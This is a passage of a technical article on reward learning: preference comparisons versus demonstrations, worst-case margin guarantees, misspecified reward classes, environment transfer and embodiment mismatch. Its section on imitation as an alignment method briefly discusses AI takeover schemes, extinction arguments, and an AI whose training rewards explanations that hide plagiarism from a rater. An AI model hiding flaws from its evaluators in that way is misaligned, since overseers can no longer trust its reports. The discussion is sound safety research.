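Suppose the weights are equally likely to be (10, 0) or (0, 10). Asking about A and B gives almost one bit of information, the most any two-way comparison can give. Asking about C and D gives none, because both weightings assign the same probability to each answer. Bıyık and colleagues also proved that collecting demonstrations before choosing questions gives at least as much information as the reverse order, since the algorithm can then use the demonstrations to choose its questions.

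Palan and colleagues asked fifteen people to train a real robot arm once with Bayesian IRL, using five demonstrations, and once with DemPref, using one demonstration and fifteen questions. Participants significantly preferred DemPref and the robot it trained. The IRL robot often didn't reach for its goal, because the learned reward put too much weight on avoiding an obstacle that was closer in the test than in training. But participants didn't find DemPref easier to use, and several complained about waiting around 45 seconds for each question.

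### What the data cost and cover

In a preference comparison, the designer or an algorithm chooses the alternatives and can pick ones that test whatever is still uncertain about the reward. With a demonstration, the alternatives are the other policies possible in the environment, and finding the strongest one requires a solver. Demonstrations therefore take more computation and a more skilled person than comparisons, but fewer are needed.

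Ibarz, Leike and colleagues (2018), in *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari*, estimate that comparisons provide only a few hundred bits an hour. Their full schedule used 6,800 comparisons of 1.7-second clips. Adding demonstrations typically halved the human time needed to reach the same performance. In Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye, comparisons alone led to no progress. Both games are hard to explore, and people can't reward good play that the learner never finds.

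Comparing more than two clips at a time may save effort. In a study of ten reinforcement learning practitioners, *Interactive Groupwise Comparison for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) found an average reward of 1,043 with an interface for comparing groups and 648 with one for pairs, but the sample was too small for the difference to be statistically significant. *Beyond Pairwise Feedback* (2026) replaced the person with a vision-language model. Ranking one group per round took 182 calls to the model, compared with 728 for pairs. The robot opened a drawer in 49 per cent of attempts with group ranking and 89 per cent with pairs, although with five runs this difference wasn't significant either.

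A demonstration implies that other behaviour is no better, but it doesn't rank the alternatives. A preference comparison can rank two poor trips, and *Learning from Preferences and Mixed Demonstrations in General Settings* (2025) also uses ranked demonstrations of what to avoid. A person can also prefer a trip that they could never have driven, or one that they wouldn't have chosen to drive. For example, Palan and colleagues cite research in which people wanted autonomous cars to drive less aggressively than they did themselves. *Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2025) extends comparisons from single trips to whole collections of trips by two other drivers.

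### When the learner overtakes the demonstrator

Some methods turn demonstrations into comparisons automatically. Ibarz and colleagues paired clips of the learner's early play with random clips from the demonstrations and recorded the demonstrated clip as preferred. In the Atari game Private Eye, this was the only way they found to stop comparisons from making the learner worse than plain imitation. SPIN, a method for fine-tuning language models, also assumes that demonstrations are preferred to the learner's own output.

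The preference becomes false once the learner is better than the demonstrator, as with the extra copies of D above. Each new pair then lowers the reward for whatever made the learner better. Ibarz and colleagues limited this risk by creating these pairs only from the learner's initial play.

The assumption can also do harm when it is built into the policy's training. In the racing game Enduro, where learners surpassed the weak demonstrator in every condition, adding demonstrations made the results worse even without automatic pairs. The policy's training still included a large-margin term that ranked the demonstrator's actions above all others. Brown and colleagues argue in the T-REX paper that this term is why the method often performs much worse than the demonstrator.

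A person can correct the false preference if the method allows it. In one version of DemPref, the user ranks the stored demonstration alongside two new trajectories, and the top-ranked of the three is used as the demonstration in the next question. In a lunar-lander task that started with a poor demonstration, this version did as well after ten questions as the version without replacement did after about twenty. The benefit was smaller when the first demonstration was good.

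### The choice of alternatives shapes the reward

The set of alternatives affects the learned reward even when every answer is correct. Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026), in *Reward Learning from Best-of-N Preference Data*, studied a common way of collecting comparisons for language models. A model generates N answers, a judge picks the best, and the dataset pairs it with a rejected answer. If the rejected answer is a separate random draw from the same model, the reward that minimises the Bradley–Terry loss is, apart from a constant,

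r(y) = log [ probability that y is the best of N / probability that the model generates y ]

When no single answer is common, this is approximately (N − 1) log F(y), where F(y) is the share of the model's answers that are no better than y. The reward therefore puts answers in the right order, but it reflects their rank in the pool and not how much better one is than another. The margin between an answer at the 90th percentile and the median answer is 0.59 when N is 2 and 8.8 when N is 16, so the reward's scale depends on how the data were collected instead of how consistently people choose.

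In practice, the rejected answer usually comes from the same N candidates, and the formula is then an approximation that improves as N grows. A larger N widens the margin between the two answers, which makes their order easier to learn, but the comparisons then concentrate on the very best answers and rarely cover those in between. In a synthetic test, N = 2 was up to 10 per cent more accurate than N = 8 with 131,072 comparisons, but larger values of N were more accurate when data were scarce. With real prompts, training on 2,048 comparisons at N = 16 gave the same accuracy as training on 8,192 at N = 2, but required twice as many generated answers. Another reward model judged the answers, so this test measured agreement with that model, not with people.

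Changing the pool of answers has a similar effect. Pukdee and colleagues found that including more low-scoring answers improved accuracy on a safety dataset, while including more high-scoring ones reduced it. Separating harmful answers from acceptable ones is easier when the pool contains many mediocre answers between them.

*On The Fragility of Learned Reward Functions* (McKinney et al., 2023) reports a related problem with a simulated cheetah. Training the policy for longer between rounds of labelling, with the same total number of comparisons, improved that policy, but new policies trained from scratch on the final reward did worse. This is probably because most of the compared clips then showed good running, so the reward gave little guidance to an untrained policy. In a small gridworld, single reward networks caused a similar failure by assigning spuriously high rewards to places that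 the comparisons barely covered, and averaging five networks fixed it.

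## What does the worst-case guarantee protect against?

A positive worst-case margin means that no allowed rival policy scores higher than the demonstrator under the chosen reward. The guarantee does not protect against choosing the wrong reward. The outer step picks the reward that most favours the demonstrator, but people affected by the learned behaviour will worry about the reward under which that behaviour does worst.

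The chosen reward can be wrong because there were too few demonstrations, because the true reward lies outside the class the method searched, or because the demonstrator made mistakes. A reward that was good enough for the original environment can also fail in a new one. Different theorems, with different assumptions, cover these four threats.

### The worst rival and the worst reward

*Learning safe policies with expert guidance* (Huang, Wu and colleagues, 2018) gives an example with two routes, top and bottom. The true reward is w₁, w₂ or a weighted average of them. The top route has a return of 100 under w₁ and 70 under w₂, and the bottom route has a return of 90 under both. The demonstrator takes the top route.

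Maximising the worst-case margin selects w₁, under which the demonstrator's top route earns 10 more than the bottom route. Apprenticeship learning also takes the top route. Because the bottom route earns less under w₁, no policy is guaranteed to earn more than the demonstrator. The value of the game is therefore zero, and copying the demonstrator is the only solution. If the true reward is w₂, copying earns 70.

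Huang and colleagues solve a different problem:

maximise over π { minimum over consistent r of J(π, r) }

A reward is consistent if the demonstrator's return under it is at most ε below the best possible. With ε = 25, both w₁ and w₂ are consistent, since the top route's return under w₂ is only 20 below the best possible. The solution is the bottom route, which guarantees 90.

A third rule minimises the largest regret, where regret is the shortfall from the best policy under a given reward. If the driver takes the bottom route on two trips in three, the regret is 6.7 under both w₁ and w₂, and no other mixture does better.

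| Rule | Choice | Return under w₁ | Return under w₂ | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never trail the demonstrator | Top | 100 | 70 | 20 |
| Highest guaranteed return | Bottom | 90 | 90 | 10 |
| Smallest largest regret | Bottom on two trips in three | 93.3 | 83.3 | 6.7 |

The advantage of the cautious policy depends on how much we doubt the demonstrator. For ε up to 20, the top route guarantees a return of 90 − ε. If we trust the demonstrator completely, ε is zero and both routes guarantee 90.

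Adding a constant to every route's return under one candidate reward can change the cautious rule's choice, even though it doesn't change which route is better under that reward. For example, if we add 50 to both routes' returns under w₂, the top route guarantees 100 and the bottom route 90, so the rule switches to the top route. Regret and the lead over the demonstrator are unaffected because they are differences in return under a single reward, so the constant cancels. The cautious rule therefore makes sense only if the designer can say what a return of zero means under every candidate reward.

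The same solver as before also works for the cautious problem. To test whether a candidate reward is consistent, Huang and colleagues find the best policy under it. If that policy beats the demonstrator by more than ε, the reward is inconsistent, and the policy gives an inequality that every consistent reward must satisfy. Their exact algorithm runs in polynomial time but is slow in practice. After T rounds, a faster algorithm comes within order 1/√T of the best guarantee.

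### Too few demonstrations

Abbeel and Ng's bound on the number of demonstrations grows with 1/ε², so halving the permitted error ε quadruples the bound. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour prove a faster rate for the version with an entropy bonus. They measure error by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is how much lower, on average, the learned policy's log probability for a demonstrated trip is than the demonstrator's. If some reward in the class explains the demonstrator exactly, this error shrinks in proportion to 1/n, where n is the number of recorded trips.

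The demonstrations enter the objective only through their average features. Estimating that average from n recorded trips tilts the objective by an amount of order 1/√n. The entropy bonus makes the objective a smooth bowl, so the tilt moves its lowest point by a similar amount. Near the bottom, the objective rises with the square of the distance, so its value at the shifted point is above the true minimum by an amount of order 1/n.

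In the speed-and-comfort example, if the driver follows the maximum-entropy model, classical theory predicts an average error of about 1/n for the two weights after n trips, or 0.01 after 100 trips. The proof assumes that the reward is a weighted sum of bounded features, the entropy bonus is positive, the number of demonstrations exceeds a minimum, and every weight affects behaviour. The demonstrator does not have to visit every state. When each action has only one possible outcome, a matching lower bound shows that no method can estimate the weights at a faster rate.

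The faster rate doesn't fully carry over to returns. By Pinsker's inequality, a KL error of K allows the expected return to differ by up to √(K/2) times the range of possible returns. A KL error of 0.01 therefore allows a difference of up to 7 per cent of that range, and halving that limit still takes four times as many demonstrations.

Chance events make the weights harder to estimate. For example, a run of green lights raises the recorded speed of a trip, although the driver didn't choose the lights. Maximum likelihood avoids this noise by scoring only the driver's choices, but this makes the optimisation problem non-convex. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour leave open whether any method can be both statistically optimal and computationally practical when outcomes are uncertain.

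Joshi, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Answer from Correct Demonstrations*, study single decisions, such as answering a question that has many correct answers. They assume only that the true reward belongs to a known list of N candidates, each giving scores between 0 and 1. Their method, which resembles Syed and Schapire's, finds a policy within ε of the demonstrator's average score from a number of demonstrations of order

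(log N)/ε + Δ(log N)/ε²

where Δ is the demonstrator's own shortfall from the best possible score. For an optimal demonstrator the second term disappears, and reducing ε from 0.1 to 0.01 takes ten times as much data instead of a hundred times.

Assuming a short list of rewards is weaker than assuming a short list of policies. With ten questions and three correct answers to each, a demonstrator could use any non-empty subset of the correct answers to each question. Even if we count only policies that choose evenly within each subset, a single reward has 7¹⁰, or about 282 million, optimal policies. We don't need to know which of them the demonstrator follows to answer correctly.

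Joshi and colleagues prove that maximum likelihood can fail under this weaker assumption. Suppose one candidate reward accepts every answer. A policy that memorises the demonstrated answers and replies at random to new questions is then optimal under that reward. If each training question appears once, this policy also gives the data the highest possible likelihood.

The slower rate for imperfect demonstrators is unavoidable if the learner may give only one answer. Chakraborty and Ma (2026), in *The Statistical Benefits of Multiple Responses for Learning from Demonstrations*, explain this using a question with one correct and one incorrect answer. The demonstrator answers correctly with probability ½ + 2ε. A learner that guesses evenly scores ½, which is 2ε below the demonstrator, so it has to work out which answer the demonstrator gives more often. By my calculation, identifying that answer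 with 95 per cent confidence takes about 65 demonstrations when ε is 0.05, and about 1,700 when it is 0.01. A learner that may give two answers can give both, which guarantees that it includes the correct one.

For any demonstrator, allowing two or more answers reduces the dependence on accuracy from 1/ε² to 1/ε. Chakraborty and Ma also consider a stricter, worst-case guarantee, which must hold for every reward on the list at once but has the same rate in ε. For 1,000 candidate rewards, 1,000 demonstrations and 95 per cent confidence, their bound on the shortfall with two answers is 0.040 for one fixed reward and 0.061 for all 1,000 at once. With sixteen answers, the bounds are 0.017 and 0.038.

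These results compare the best of the learner's answers with a single answer from the demonstrator. This is fair if someone can identify the best answer, for example by running tests on a computer program. Having several answers doesn't help a driver, who can take only one route.

| Result | Demonstrator | Error measured | Growth in demonstrations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abbeel and Ng | Any | Difference in return | 1/ε² |
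| Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour | Explained by a reward in the class | KL divergence | 1/ε |
| Joshi and colleagues | Optimal | Difference in score | 1/ε |
| Joshi and colleagues | Any | Difference in score | 1/ε² |
| Chakraborty and Ma, two or more answers | Any | Best answer's shortfall from the demonstrator | 1/ε |

### A true reward outside the assumed class

More demonstrations can't correct a class of rewards that leaves out something the demonstrator cares about. In Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour's theorem, the bound on the KL error is, up to constant factors,

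KL error of the best policy in the class + a term that shrinks as 1/n

The class here contains the policies that its rewards produce with the entropy bonus. The first term is zero if one of these policies matches the demonstrator, and otherwise it does not change as n grows.

Suppose D's route passes a school, and a driver avoids the school by following A on half of trips and B on the other half. The features record speed and comfort but not schools. The driver's feature expectations are (0.5, 0.5), and maximum-entropy IRL matches them with weights of about (0.41, 0.41). The resulting policy follows A and B on 25 per cent of trips each, C on 20 per cent and D on 30 per cent.

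This policy does exactly as well as the driver under any weighting of speed and comfort, but it does 0.30 worse if the reward also subtracts one point for passing the school. The KL error is 0.68. Recording a million more trips would not change either number.

If the class misses the true reward by a small amount, we can calculate how much the guarantee weakens. Suppose scores are between 0 and 1, and the true reward never differs by more than b from some reward r on Joshi and colleagues' list. Their theorem applies to r, so the learner scores at most ε below the demonstrator under r. Switching to the true reward changes both scores by at most b each, so the true shortfall is at most ε + 2b. Errors add up over a long trip, so the 2b term can grow to 2b/(1 − γ).

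A larger class of candidate rewards reduces b and requires little extra data, since going from a thousand candidates to a million only doubles log N. A designer who is unsure whether schools matter should therefore usually include them as a feature. But more rewards will then fit the demonstrations, which matters if the environment changes.

A simple reward does not always have a simple optimal policy, and a simple policy may not be optimal for any simple reward. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour conclude that, leaving computation aside, IRL is preferable when a few reward features explain the demonstrator's behaviour but the policy is hard to describe directly, and that behavioural cloning is preferable in the opposite case.

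### An imperfect demonstrator

Slack variables let a method tolerate mistakes whose size isn't specified in advance. In *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator*, the designer instead sets a limit, εₖ, on how far demonstrator k's return can fall below the best possible return under the true reward. The method then keeps only the rewards under which every demonstrator stays within their limit.

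In the speed-and-comfort example, with non-negative weights that sum to 1, the demonstrator is 0.1 short of the best policy when the weight on speed is between 0.3 and 0.7, and further behind otherwise, as in Syed and Schapire's game. Declaring a limit of 0.1 therefore leaves only that range. If a second driver follows A, also with a limit of 0.1, the weight on speed must be at least 0.6, because A's return is w₁ and D's is 0.7. The two limits together leave only the range from 0.6 to 0.7. Although neither driver followed D, it is optimal throughout that range.

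The paper proves two worst-case bounds for this method. Both limit how far the truly optimal policy can fall short of the best return under any reward that remains. The first bound is small if some mixture of the demonstrators behaves almost optimally and their declared limits are tight. The second doesn't need anyone to be nearly optimal, but it requires that, for every seriously wrong reward, some demonstrator's limit rules it out, as the second driver's limit did above. The paper also constructs problems in which a maximum-entropy method and a ranking method keep a fixed error even as the first bound approaches zero.

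An experiment tested the second bound on a 20 by 20 grid with 20 portals that offered shortcuts. Each demonstrator knew about only one portal. As the number of demonstrators rose from 1 to 20, the optimal policy's average shortfall under the learned reward fell from 0.389 to 0.043. Under a maximum-entropy reward, it fell only from 0.564 to 0.550. A small language-model test used five demonstrators, each of whom could use only one of five arithmetic tools. On average, the method ranked the optimal answer above a nearly optimal one 70 per cent of the time, compared with 32 per cent for maximum entropy.

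This protection depends on the declared limits. In the speed-and-comfort example, a limit of 0.05 for the first driver leaves no possible reward, because D always leads by at least 0.1. A limit that is only slightly too strict may exclude the true reward but leave others, and the designer would get no warning. A limit that is too loose excludes very few rewards. The paper suggests starting with loose limits and tightening them while monitoring performance, which requires an independent measure of performance.

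Demonstrators can also disagree because they want slightly different things. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning From Like-Minded Teachers* (Noothigattu, Yan and Procaccia, 2021) assumes that each demonstrator is optimal for a randomly perturbed version of one underlying reward. It proves that matching the demonstrators' average feature expectations gives an approximately optimal policy for the underlying reward, and that no algorithm can do better in the worst case.

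The positive half of this result follows from a short calculation. Let w be the underlying weights, w + ηᵢ those of demonstrator i, and μ* the feature expectations of the best policy under w. Demonstrator i prefers their own behaviour to that policy, so (w + ηᵢ)·μᵢ ≥ (w + ηᵢ)·μ*. Rearranging gives

w·μ* − w·μᵢ ≤ ηᵢ·(μᵢ − μ*)

A policy that matches the average features has the average of these shortfalls, which is small when the perturbations are small.

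With larger perturbations, matching can give a much lower return than another policy would. If one driver has weights (0.8, 0.2) and another has (0.2, 0.8), they choose A and B respectively. Matching their average gives a return of 0.5 under equal weights, while D would give 0.7. An algorithm that assumed equal weights would choose D and do better here, but the worst-case result means such an assumption can't improve the guarantee across all problems.

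### A changed environment

A reward can have a large margin in one environment and be useless in another. Suppose no road in the original speed-and-comfort example has ice, and we add ice as a third feature. Its value is zero for every available policy, so the demonstrator's margins over A, B and C are the same whatever weight we give it.

If the length of the weight vector is limited, maximising the margin sets the weight on ice to exactly zero, because a nonzero weight would leave less length for speed and comfort. The learned reward therefore ignores ice, even though the demonstrations gave no evidence about whether ice matters. In winter, it ranks a new route with plenty of ice and feature expectations of (0.65, 0.65) for speed and comfort above the demonstrator's route at (0.6, 0.6), however dangerous the ice is. Lazzati and Metelli accordingly call margin maximisation a heuristic that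 is justified mainly when the aim is to imitate.

Under Huang and colleagues' cautious rule, the policy instead avoids ice where it can. They limit each reward weight to between −1 and 1. Because the demonstrations give no information about ice, the worst reward consistent with them gives ice a weight of −1. They report that their trained agent avoided states with potential negative effects and imitated the demonstrator elsewhere. The rule would also make the agent avoid a new feature that was harmless or useful.

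One early response to the transfer problem was to restrict the reward. According to Lazzati and Metelli, Fu, Luo and Levine considered using the log probability of the demonstrator's actions as a reward in *Learning Robust Rewards with Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2017). This reward looked promising for imitation but could fail in new environments, so they added assumptions that shrink the set of possible rewards. One such assumption is that the reward depends only on the state. In the two-lane example from the comparison with other IRL methods, this restriction keeps the reward for being in the right lane and rules out the one for steering right, which fails when a fault swaps the controls.

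Without extra assumptions or data, we have to choose among all the feasible rewards. Lazzati and Metelli show that minimising the largest regret in the new environment, which seems a natural choice, fails if rewards can be arbitrarily large. In a simplified version of their example, a junction has two exits that lead to the same town, and the driver takes exit 1. In the new environment, exit 1 loops back to the junction and exit 2 leads to a village.

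- Suppose being in the town or the village earns k points per step, and being at the junction earns nothing. Both exits were equally good in the old environment, so this reward is feasible. In the new one, always taking exit 1 earns nothing and loses in proportion to k.
- Suppose instead that taking exit 1 earns k points and everything else earns nothing. This reward is also feasible, and any policy that sometimes takes exit 2 loses in proportion to k.

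Since k can be as large as we like, every policy has infinite worst-case regret, so the rule doesn't favour any of them. Limiting every reward to between −1 and 1 makes the worst-case regret finite, but the chosen policy then depends on the shape of the limit. That policy is also hard to compute, because finding the largest regret means maximising a convex function.

Lazzati and Metelli minimise the average regret over the feasible rewards instead. A policy's average return over many rewards equals its return under the average reward, so they need to plan only once, using that average, which they call the reward centroid. Taking the average still requires a bounded set of rewards, and simple bounds can favour some policies. In one of their examples with four deterministic policies, one of the policies is optimal for only a sixth of the rewards between −1 and 1, rather than a quarter. They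 therefore bound the values and advantages that a reward produces, which makes each deterministic policy optimal for an equal share of the rewards.

For an optimal, deterministic demonstrator, in each state the demonstrator visited, the centroid assigns 1 to the demonstrated action and 0 to every other action. For a maximum-entropy demonstrator who visits every state, the centroid is the log probability that the demonstrator takes action a in state s, log π_E(a|s).

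In the two-lane example, that formula gives the reward for steering right, so it fails when the controls are swapped. The same failure occurs in Lazzati and Metelli's gridworld simulations, where the new environment reverses the direction of every move and the learned policies repeat the demonstrated actions. The centroid is a reasonable choice if the demonstrator cares about the actions themselves, but a poor one if they care about the outcome.

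### Choosing where to watch the demonstrator

We can collect demonstrations that reduce the ambiguity about the reward instead of picking a rule to choose among the candidates. In *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Villin, Freihaut and colleagues (2026) let the learner choose the environment for each new demonstration from a fixed list. In a robotics laboratory, for instance, changing an object's weight or friction costs less than paying a skilled operator for another demonstration.

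Their algorithm first cycles through the list until its estimate of the reward is reliable. It then picks the environment where the demonstrator's behaviour would be most informative about the parts of the reward that are still uncertain. The theory assumes a reward that is a weighted sum of known features and a demonstrator who follows the maximum-entropy model with a known amount of randomness. The guarantee covers the worst environment on the list. After the first phase, and ignoring logarithms, the learned policy's shortfall there is at most of order

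d* × d / (number of demonstrations)

where d is the number of independent directions in which the listed environments can reveal the reward, and d* also reflects how noisy the demonstrations are. The number of environments on the list affects only the length of the first phase.

For an environment that isn't on the list, the bound has a second term that more data from the list can't reduce. This term measures how much the new environment depends on parts of the reward that no listed environment reveals. For example, if no listed road has ice, the learner can't learn about ice from the demonstrations, whichever roads it chooses.

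Villin and colleagues tested the method on sets of 100 small mazes. Without the first phase, it did as well after 20 demonstrations as simple cycling did after 100. The full version caught up after about 60, which suggests that the theory requires more caution than these problems need. The algorithm often chose mazes in which the demonstrator could not reach any goal. The simulated demonstrator wanders at random there, which reveals that all the reachable squares have the same reward.

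A second experiment measured transfer to 1,000 unseen environments after 100 demonstrations. The table shows the shortfall in the worst of these environments for two kinds of training list. In one, all the environments differed from each other to a similar degree, and in the other some were much more alike than others.

| Method | Similar differences | Mixed differences |
|---|---|---|
| Active choice, no first phase | 0.029 | 0.126 |
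| Active choice, with first phase | 0.029 | 0.136 |
| Cycling through the list | 0.032 | 0.196 |
| Behavioural cloning, one environment | 0.151 | 0.200 |
| IRL, one environment | 0.182 | 0.244 |

Most of the improvement on the first list came from using several environments instead of one, while active choice mattered more on the second. In the last two rows, a reward learned in a single environment transferred worse than a policy copied in one, which weakens the argument that a learned reward carries over to new situations. However, the features were one-hot encodings of states and actions, so the reward had no meaningful features, such as speed limits, to carry over. Well-chosen features might reverse the result.

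## What happens when the learner cannot copy the demonstrator?

The worst-case margin cannot be positive if one of the rival policies matches the demonstrator. But some learners have no such policy. For example, a robot without a sense of touch may never insert a peg as deftly as a person. The margin then stays positive however long the learner trains, and equals the distance from the demonstrator to the nearest mixture of the learner's policies. The best weights point from that mixture towards the demonstrator, so they reward whatever distinguishes the two, even if it has nothing to do with the task.

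In an Arbital article comparing apprenticeship learning and mimicry, AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano gives the example of a video game. A person plays for a high score and sometimes collects a star, but the learner cannot learn to collect stars. Abbeel and Ng's algorithm may then identify collecting a star as the best sign of a human player. A learner trained to collect stars could score very few points, even if it could have matched the human's score.

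Suppose the learner has two policies. P plays for score and ignores the stars, while Q chases stars and rarely gets one.

| Policy | Score | Stars | Return under the best weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Demonstrator | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.608 |
| P | 1.0 | 0 | 0.124 |
| Q | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.124 |

The mixture nearest to the demonstrator follows P on four runs in five and Q on the other, which gives (0.84, 0.02). The gap from there to the demonstrator is (0.06, 0.48), so the worst-case margin is 0.484 and the best weights are about (0.12, 0.99). The weight on stars is eight times the weight on score. P and Q tie under these weights, so a solver may return Q, which scores 0.2, instead of P, which scores 1.0.

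Abbeel and Ng's final mixture does better, averaging a score of 0.84. Syed and Schapire's game guards more against the possibility that only stars matter. Its policy player follows Q on two-thirds of runs and scores 0.47 on average. The game's value is never negative when some policy matches the demonstrator, but here it is −0.43.

### An error that more data cannot remove

*Efficient Imitation under Misspecification* separates the error that arises when the learner cannot copy the demonstrator from errors caused by an imperfect search or too few demonstrations. More computation can fix the search and more demonstrations can fix the shortage of data, but neither gives a robot a human body or lets a driverless car recognise hand gestures at a junction.

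The paper proves that, with enough demonstrations and known dynamics, a learner can get within

[3 / (1 − γ)] × (smallest difference between the learner's visits and the demonstrator's)

of the demonstrator's return. The difference is the sum of the absolute gaps in how often the two visit each state-action pair. If the learner's closest policy puts a tenth of its visits in the wrong places, the sum is 0.2, and the bound allows a loss of 60 per cent of the largest possible return. The method behind this bound compares every pair of policies, which is impractical for neural networks. Without further assumptions, some problems with H yes-or-no decisions require on the order of 2^H queries, even if the learner can ask for the demonstrator's expected return after any action.

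The paper's practical target is the available policy with the smallest shortfall under the worst-case reward. In the video game, this is one of the two mixtures above, with a score of 0.84 or 0.47 depending on how we limit the weights. It is best only in the sense that it guards against every allowed reward, including those that count only stars.

To find such a policy faster, the paper's algorithm, GUITAR, starts training from states that the learner can reach rather than from the demonstrator's states. In two maze tests, a barrier or a time limit stopped a simulated four-legged robot from following the demonstrated route. GUITAR learned faster than a method that started from the demonstrator's states, and in the more severe test it was the only interactive method that succeeded. However, the researchers took GUITAR's starting states from the best policy available to the learner, so they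 had already solved the problem once to get them.

### Rewards that detect irrelevant differences

A learned reward can also depend on differences that the learner doesn't control. Żołna, Reed and colleagues (2019), in *Task-Relevant Adversarial Imitation Learning*, measured this with a simulated robot arm that learned to lift a red block from camera images and 100 human demonstrations. They used a version of GAIL, whose discriminator supplies the reward. The arm earned one point for every step with the block lifted, up to 200. GAIL averaged about 165 points, but only about 30 when the researchers added two irrelevant blocks.

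The discriminator had memorised where the blocks started in the 100 demonstrations. When the researchers started the learner's training runs from those positions, GAIL did much better. The discriminator also classified 25 new human demonstrations as the learner's. The problem gets worse as the learner improves, because its lifting then looks more like the human's and the discriminator has to rely on other clues.

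Żołna and colleagues' remedy, TRAIL, uses the first ten frames of each recording, before either the human or the robot has done anything useful. If the discriminator classifies at least half of these frames correctly, training adjusts it to classify them less accurately. With the extra blocks present, TRAIL scored about 180 points, but it scored only about 10 without random distortions of the camera images.

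*Regularizing Adversarial Imitation Learning Using Causal Invariance* (2023) instead looks for features that remain informative across demonstrations from several settings. Neither remedy is designed to handle the star. Collecting the star is part of how the human plays, so it wouldn't show up in the opening frames, and it could distinguish the human from the learner in every setting. Critics that judge language models' output can similarly learn to detect a writer's style.

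### Asking the demonstrator to adapt

Christiano's remedy is for the human to stop collecting stars. Arbital's *Mimicry and meeting halfway* describes this as a game for three players:

- The human always completes the task, and otherwise tries to be mistaken for the AI.
- The AI tries to be mistaken for the human.
- An evaluator, also an AI, tries to tell them apart.

The evaluator must be able to distinguish success from failure. The human always succeeds, so if the evaluator can't tell the human and the AI apart when the game reaches equilibrium, the AI must be succeeding too.

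In the video game, the human could give up the stars and use the time saved to raise the score from 0.9 to 1.0. The demonstration would then match P exactly, and the margin would fall to zero. If the human gave up the stars but still scored only 0.9, the margin would fall to 0.012, and the mixture closest to the demonstration would also score about 0.90. The reward would still be useless by itself, because its weights would be about (−0.12, −0.99), which penalise both score and stars, and P and Q would tie again. The remedy therefore gives the learner a good policy, but not necessarily a reward worth reusing.

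This approach works only for tasks that the demonstrator and the learner can both do in a way that looks the same to the evaluator. If a person can only walk and a robot can only crawl, both can cross a room, but not in the same way. The person also has to understand how the evaluator tells the two apart. If the evaluator is a weighted sum of features, they can read the weights. If it is a neural network, they would need explanations or a lot of trial and error, and perhaps help from other AI systems.

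Christiano suggests reducing the work by involving a person in only a few of the AI's decisions once the system is in use. In those cases, the system would pause while the person, without seeing the AI's choice, chose an action and tried to make it look like the AI's. The evaluator would then guess which action was whose, and the AI would be rewarded if the evaluator guessed wrong.

*Feasibility-aware Imitation Learning from Observation with Multimodal Feedback* (Takahashi, Sasaki and Matsubara, 2026) presents a related practical method. People demonstrate a task with a hand-mounted device, and visual and haptic feedback indicates which of their motions the robot could reproduce, so they can change how they do the task.

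When the demonstrator can't adapt, the learner can ignore part of the demonstration. *Experience-Based Feasibility-Aware Generative Adversarial Imitation from Observation under Embodiment Mismatch* (2026) gives less weight to movements that the robot's experience suggests it can't make. *Learning When to Stop* (2026) lets the learner stop partway through a task and extends its analysis to demonstrators whom no available policy can match.

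### Is imitation a good way to align AI?

Arbital's *Against mimicry* sets out Christiano's case for and against imitation as a safety method. An AI that only does what its user would do won't devise an elaborate scheme to take over the world unless the user would, and this guarantee is easy to understand. Meeting halfway keeps some of this safety because the human makes all the decisions about how to achieve the task, and the AI never searches for actions that bring about an outcome.

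The guarantee holds only if the learner imitates the demonstrator exactly. Suppose a person stacks blocks in 3 seconds on 95 per cent of attempts and knocks them over on the rest. A robot needs 10 seconds to stack them but can knock them over just as the person does. We would want the robot to stack slowly, but the person never does that, so by many natural measures the robot imitates the person best by failing every time. The Jensen–Shannon divergence, which GAIL minimises, is 0.69 if the robot always stacks slowly and 0.59 if it always fails.

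Comparing feature expectations can avoid this. Suppose one feature records whether the tower stands and another whether it was finished within 3 seconds. The person's feature expectations are (0.95, 0.95), while slow stacking gives (1, 0) and failure gives (0, 0). The mixture of these two that comes closest to the person stacks slowly on 95 per cent of attempts. But the maximum-margin weights are (0, 1), which reward only speed. Slow stacking and failure both score 0, so a solver that receives only this reward would not favour building the tower over failing.

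A defender of imitation could reply that a good enough predictor will eventually learn whatever human behaviour it is able to learn, and that finding a different way to succeed is more than imitation requires. In *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe*, Cohen and Hutter (2025) examine six arguments, one of them from Christiano, that an advanced system trained to imitate people could cause human extinction, and explain why they think the arguments fail. Their paper is about whether imitation is dangerous, so it does not address the problem in the block-stacking example, where a robot that always knocks over the blocks is safe but not useful.

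Christiano's fallback is to maximise either a reward learned by IRL or a person's rating of each action. Both have weaknesses. Someone who always builds perfect towers quickly never shows whether building slowly is better than building a crooked tower, so their demonstrations give IRL little evidence about the compromises a clumsier robot must make.

A rater can judge those compromises directly, but may know less than the AI about how it produced its work. For example, an AI can plagiarise a drawing after looking at one picture, but a rater may have to check every existing picture to rule out plagiarism. Showing the rater how the AI made the drawing would help, if the rater could follow the process. Asking the AI for an explanation is riskier, because training would also reward explanations that hide the copying. A reward learned by IRL doesn't avoid this problem, because it can fail to penalise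 the same flaws that a rater would miss.

### Training against a set of rewards

*Rethinking Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Zhou and Li, 2024) proposes keeping many candidate rewards instead of only the one with the largest margin. Zhou and Li call a reward task-aligned if every acceptable policy has a higher return under it than every unacceptable one. A reward can meet this condition even if the demonstrator isn't optimal under it, so a reward that fits the demonstrations less closely may be a better guide to the task.

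Their candidates are all the rewards whose worst-case margin is at least δ. The method, PAGAR, then solves

minimise over π { maximum over candidate r of [ best return under r − J(π, r) ] }

As in the two-route example in the last section, PAGAR chooses the policy whose largest regret is smallest. It trains a second policy, the antagonist, to estimate the best return under the current reward. In each round, PAGAR improves both policies, then changes the reward to increase the antagonist's return relative to the main policy's. A penalty keeps the reward's margin from falling below δ.

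We can apply the rule to the video game, using non-negative weights that sum to 1.

| δ | Weight on score | Runs that follow P | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.433 (the maximum) | 0.11 | Any share | 0.2 to 1.0 |
| 0.4 | 0 to 0.17 | 33% | 0.47 |
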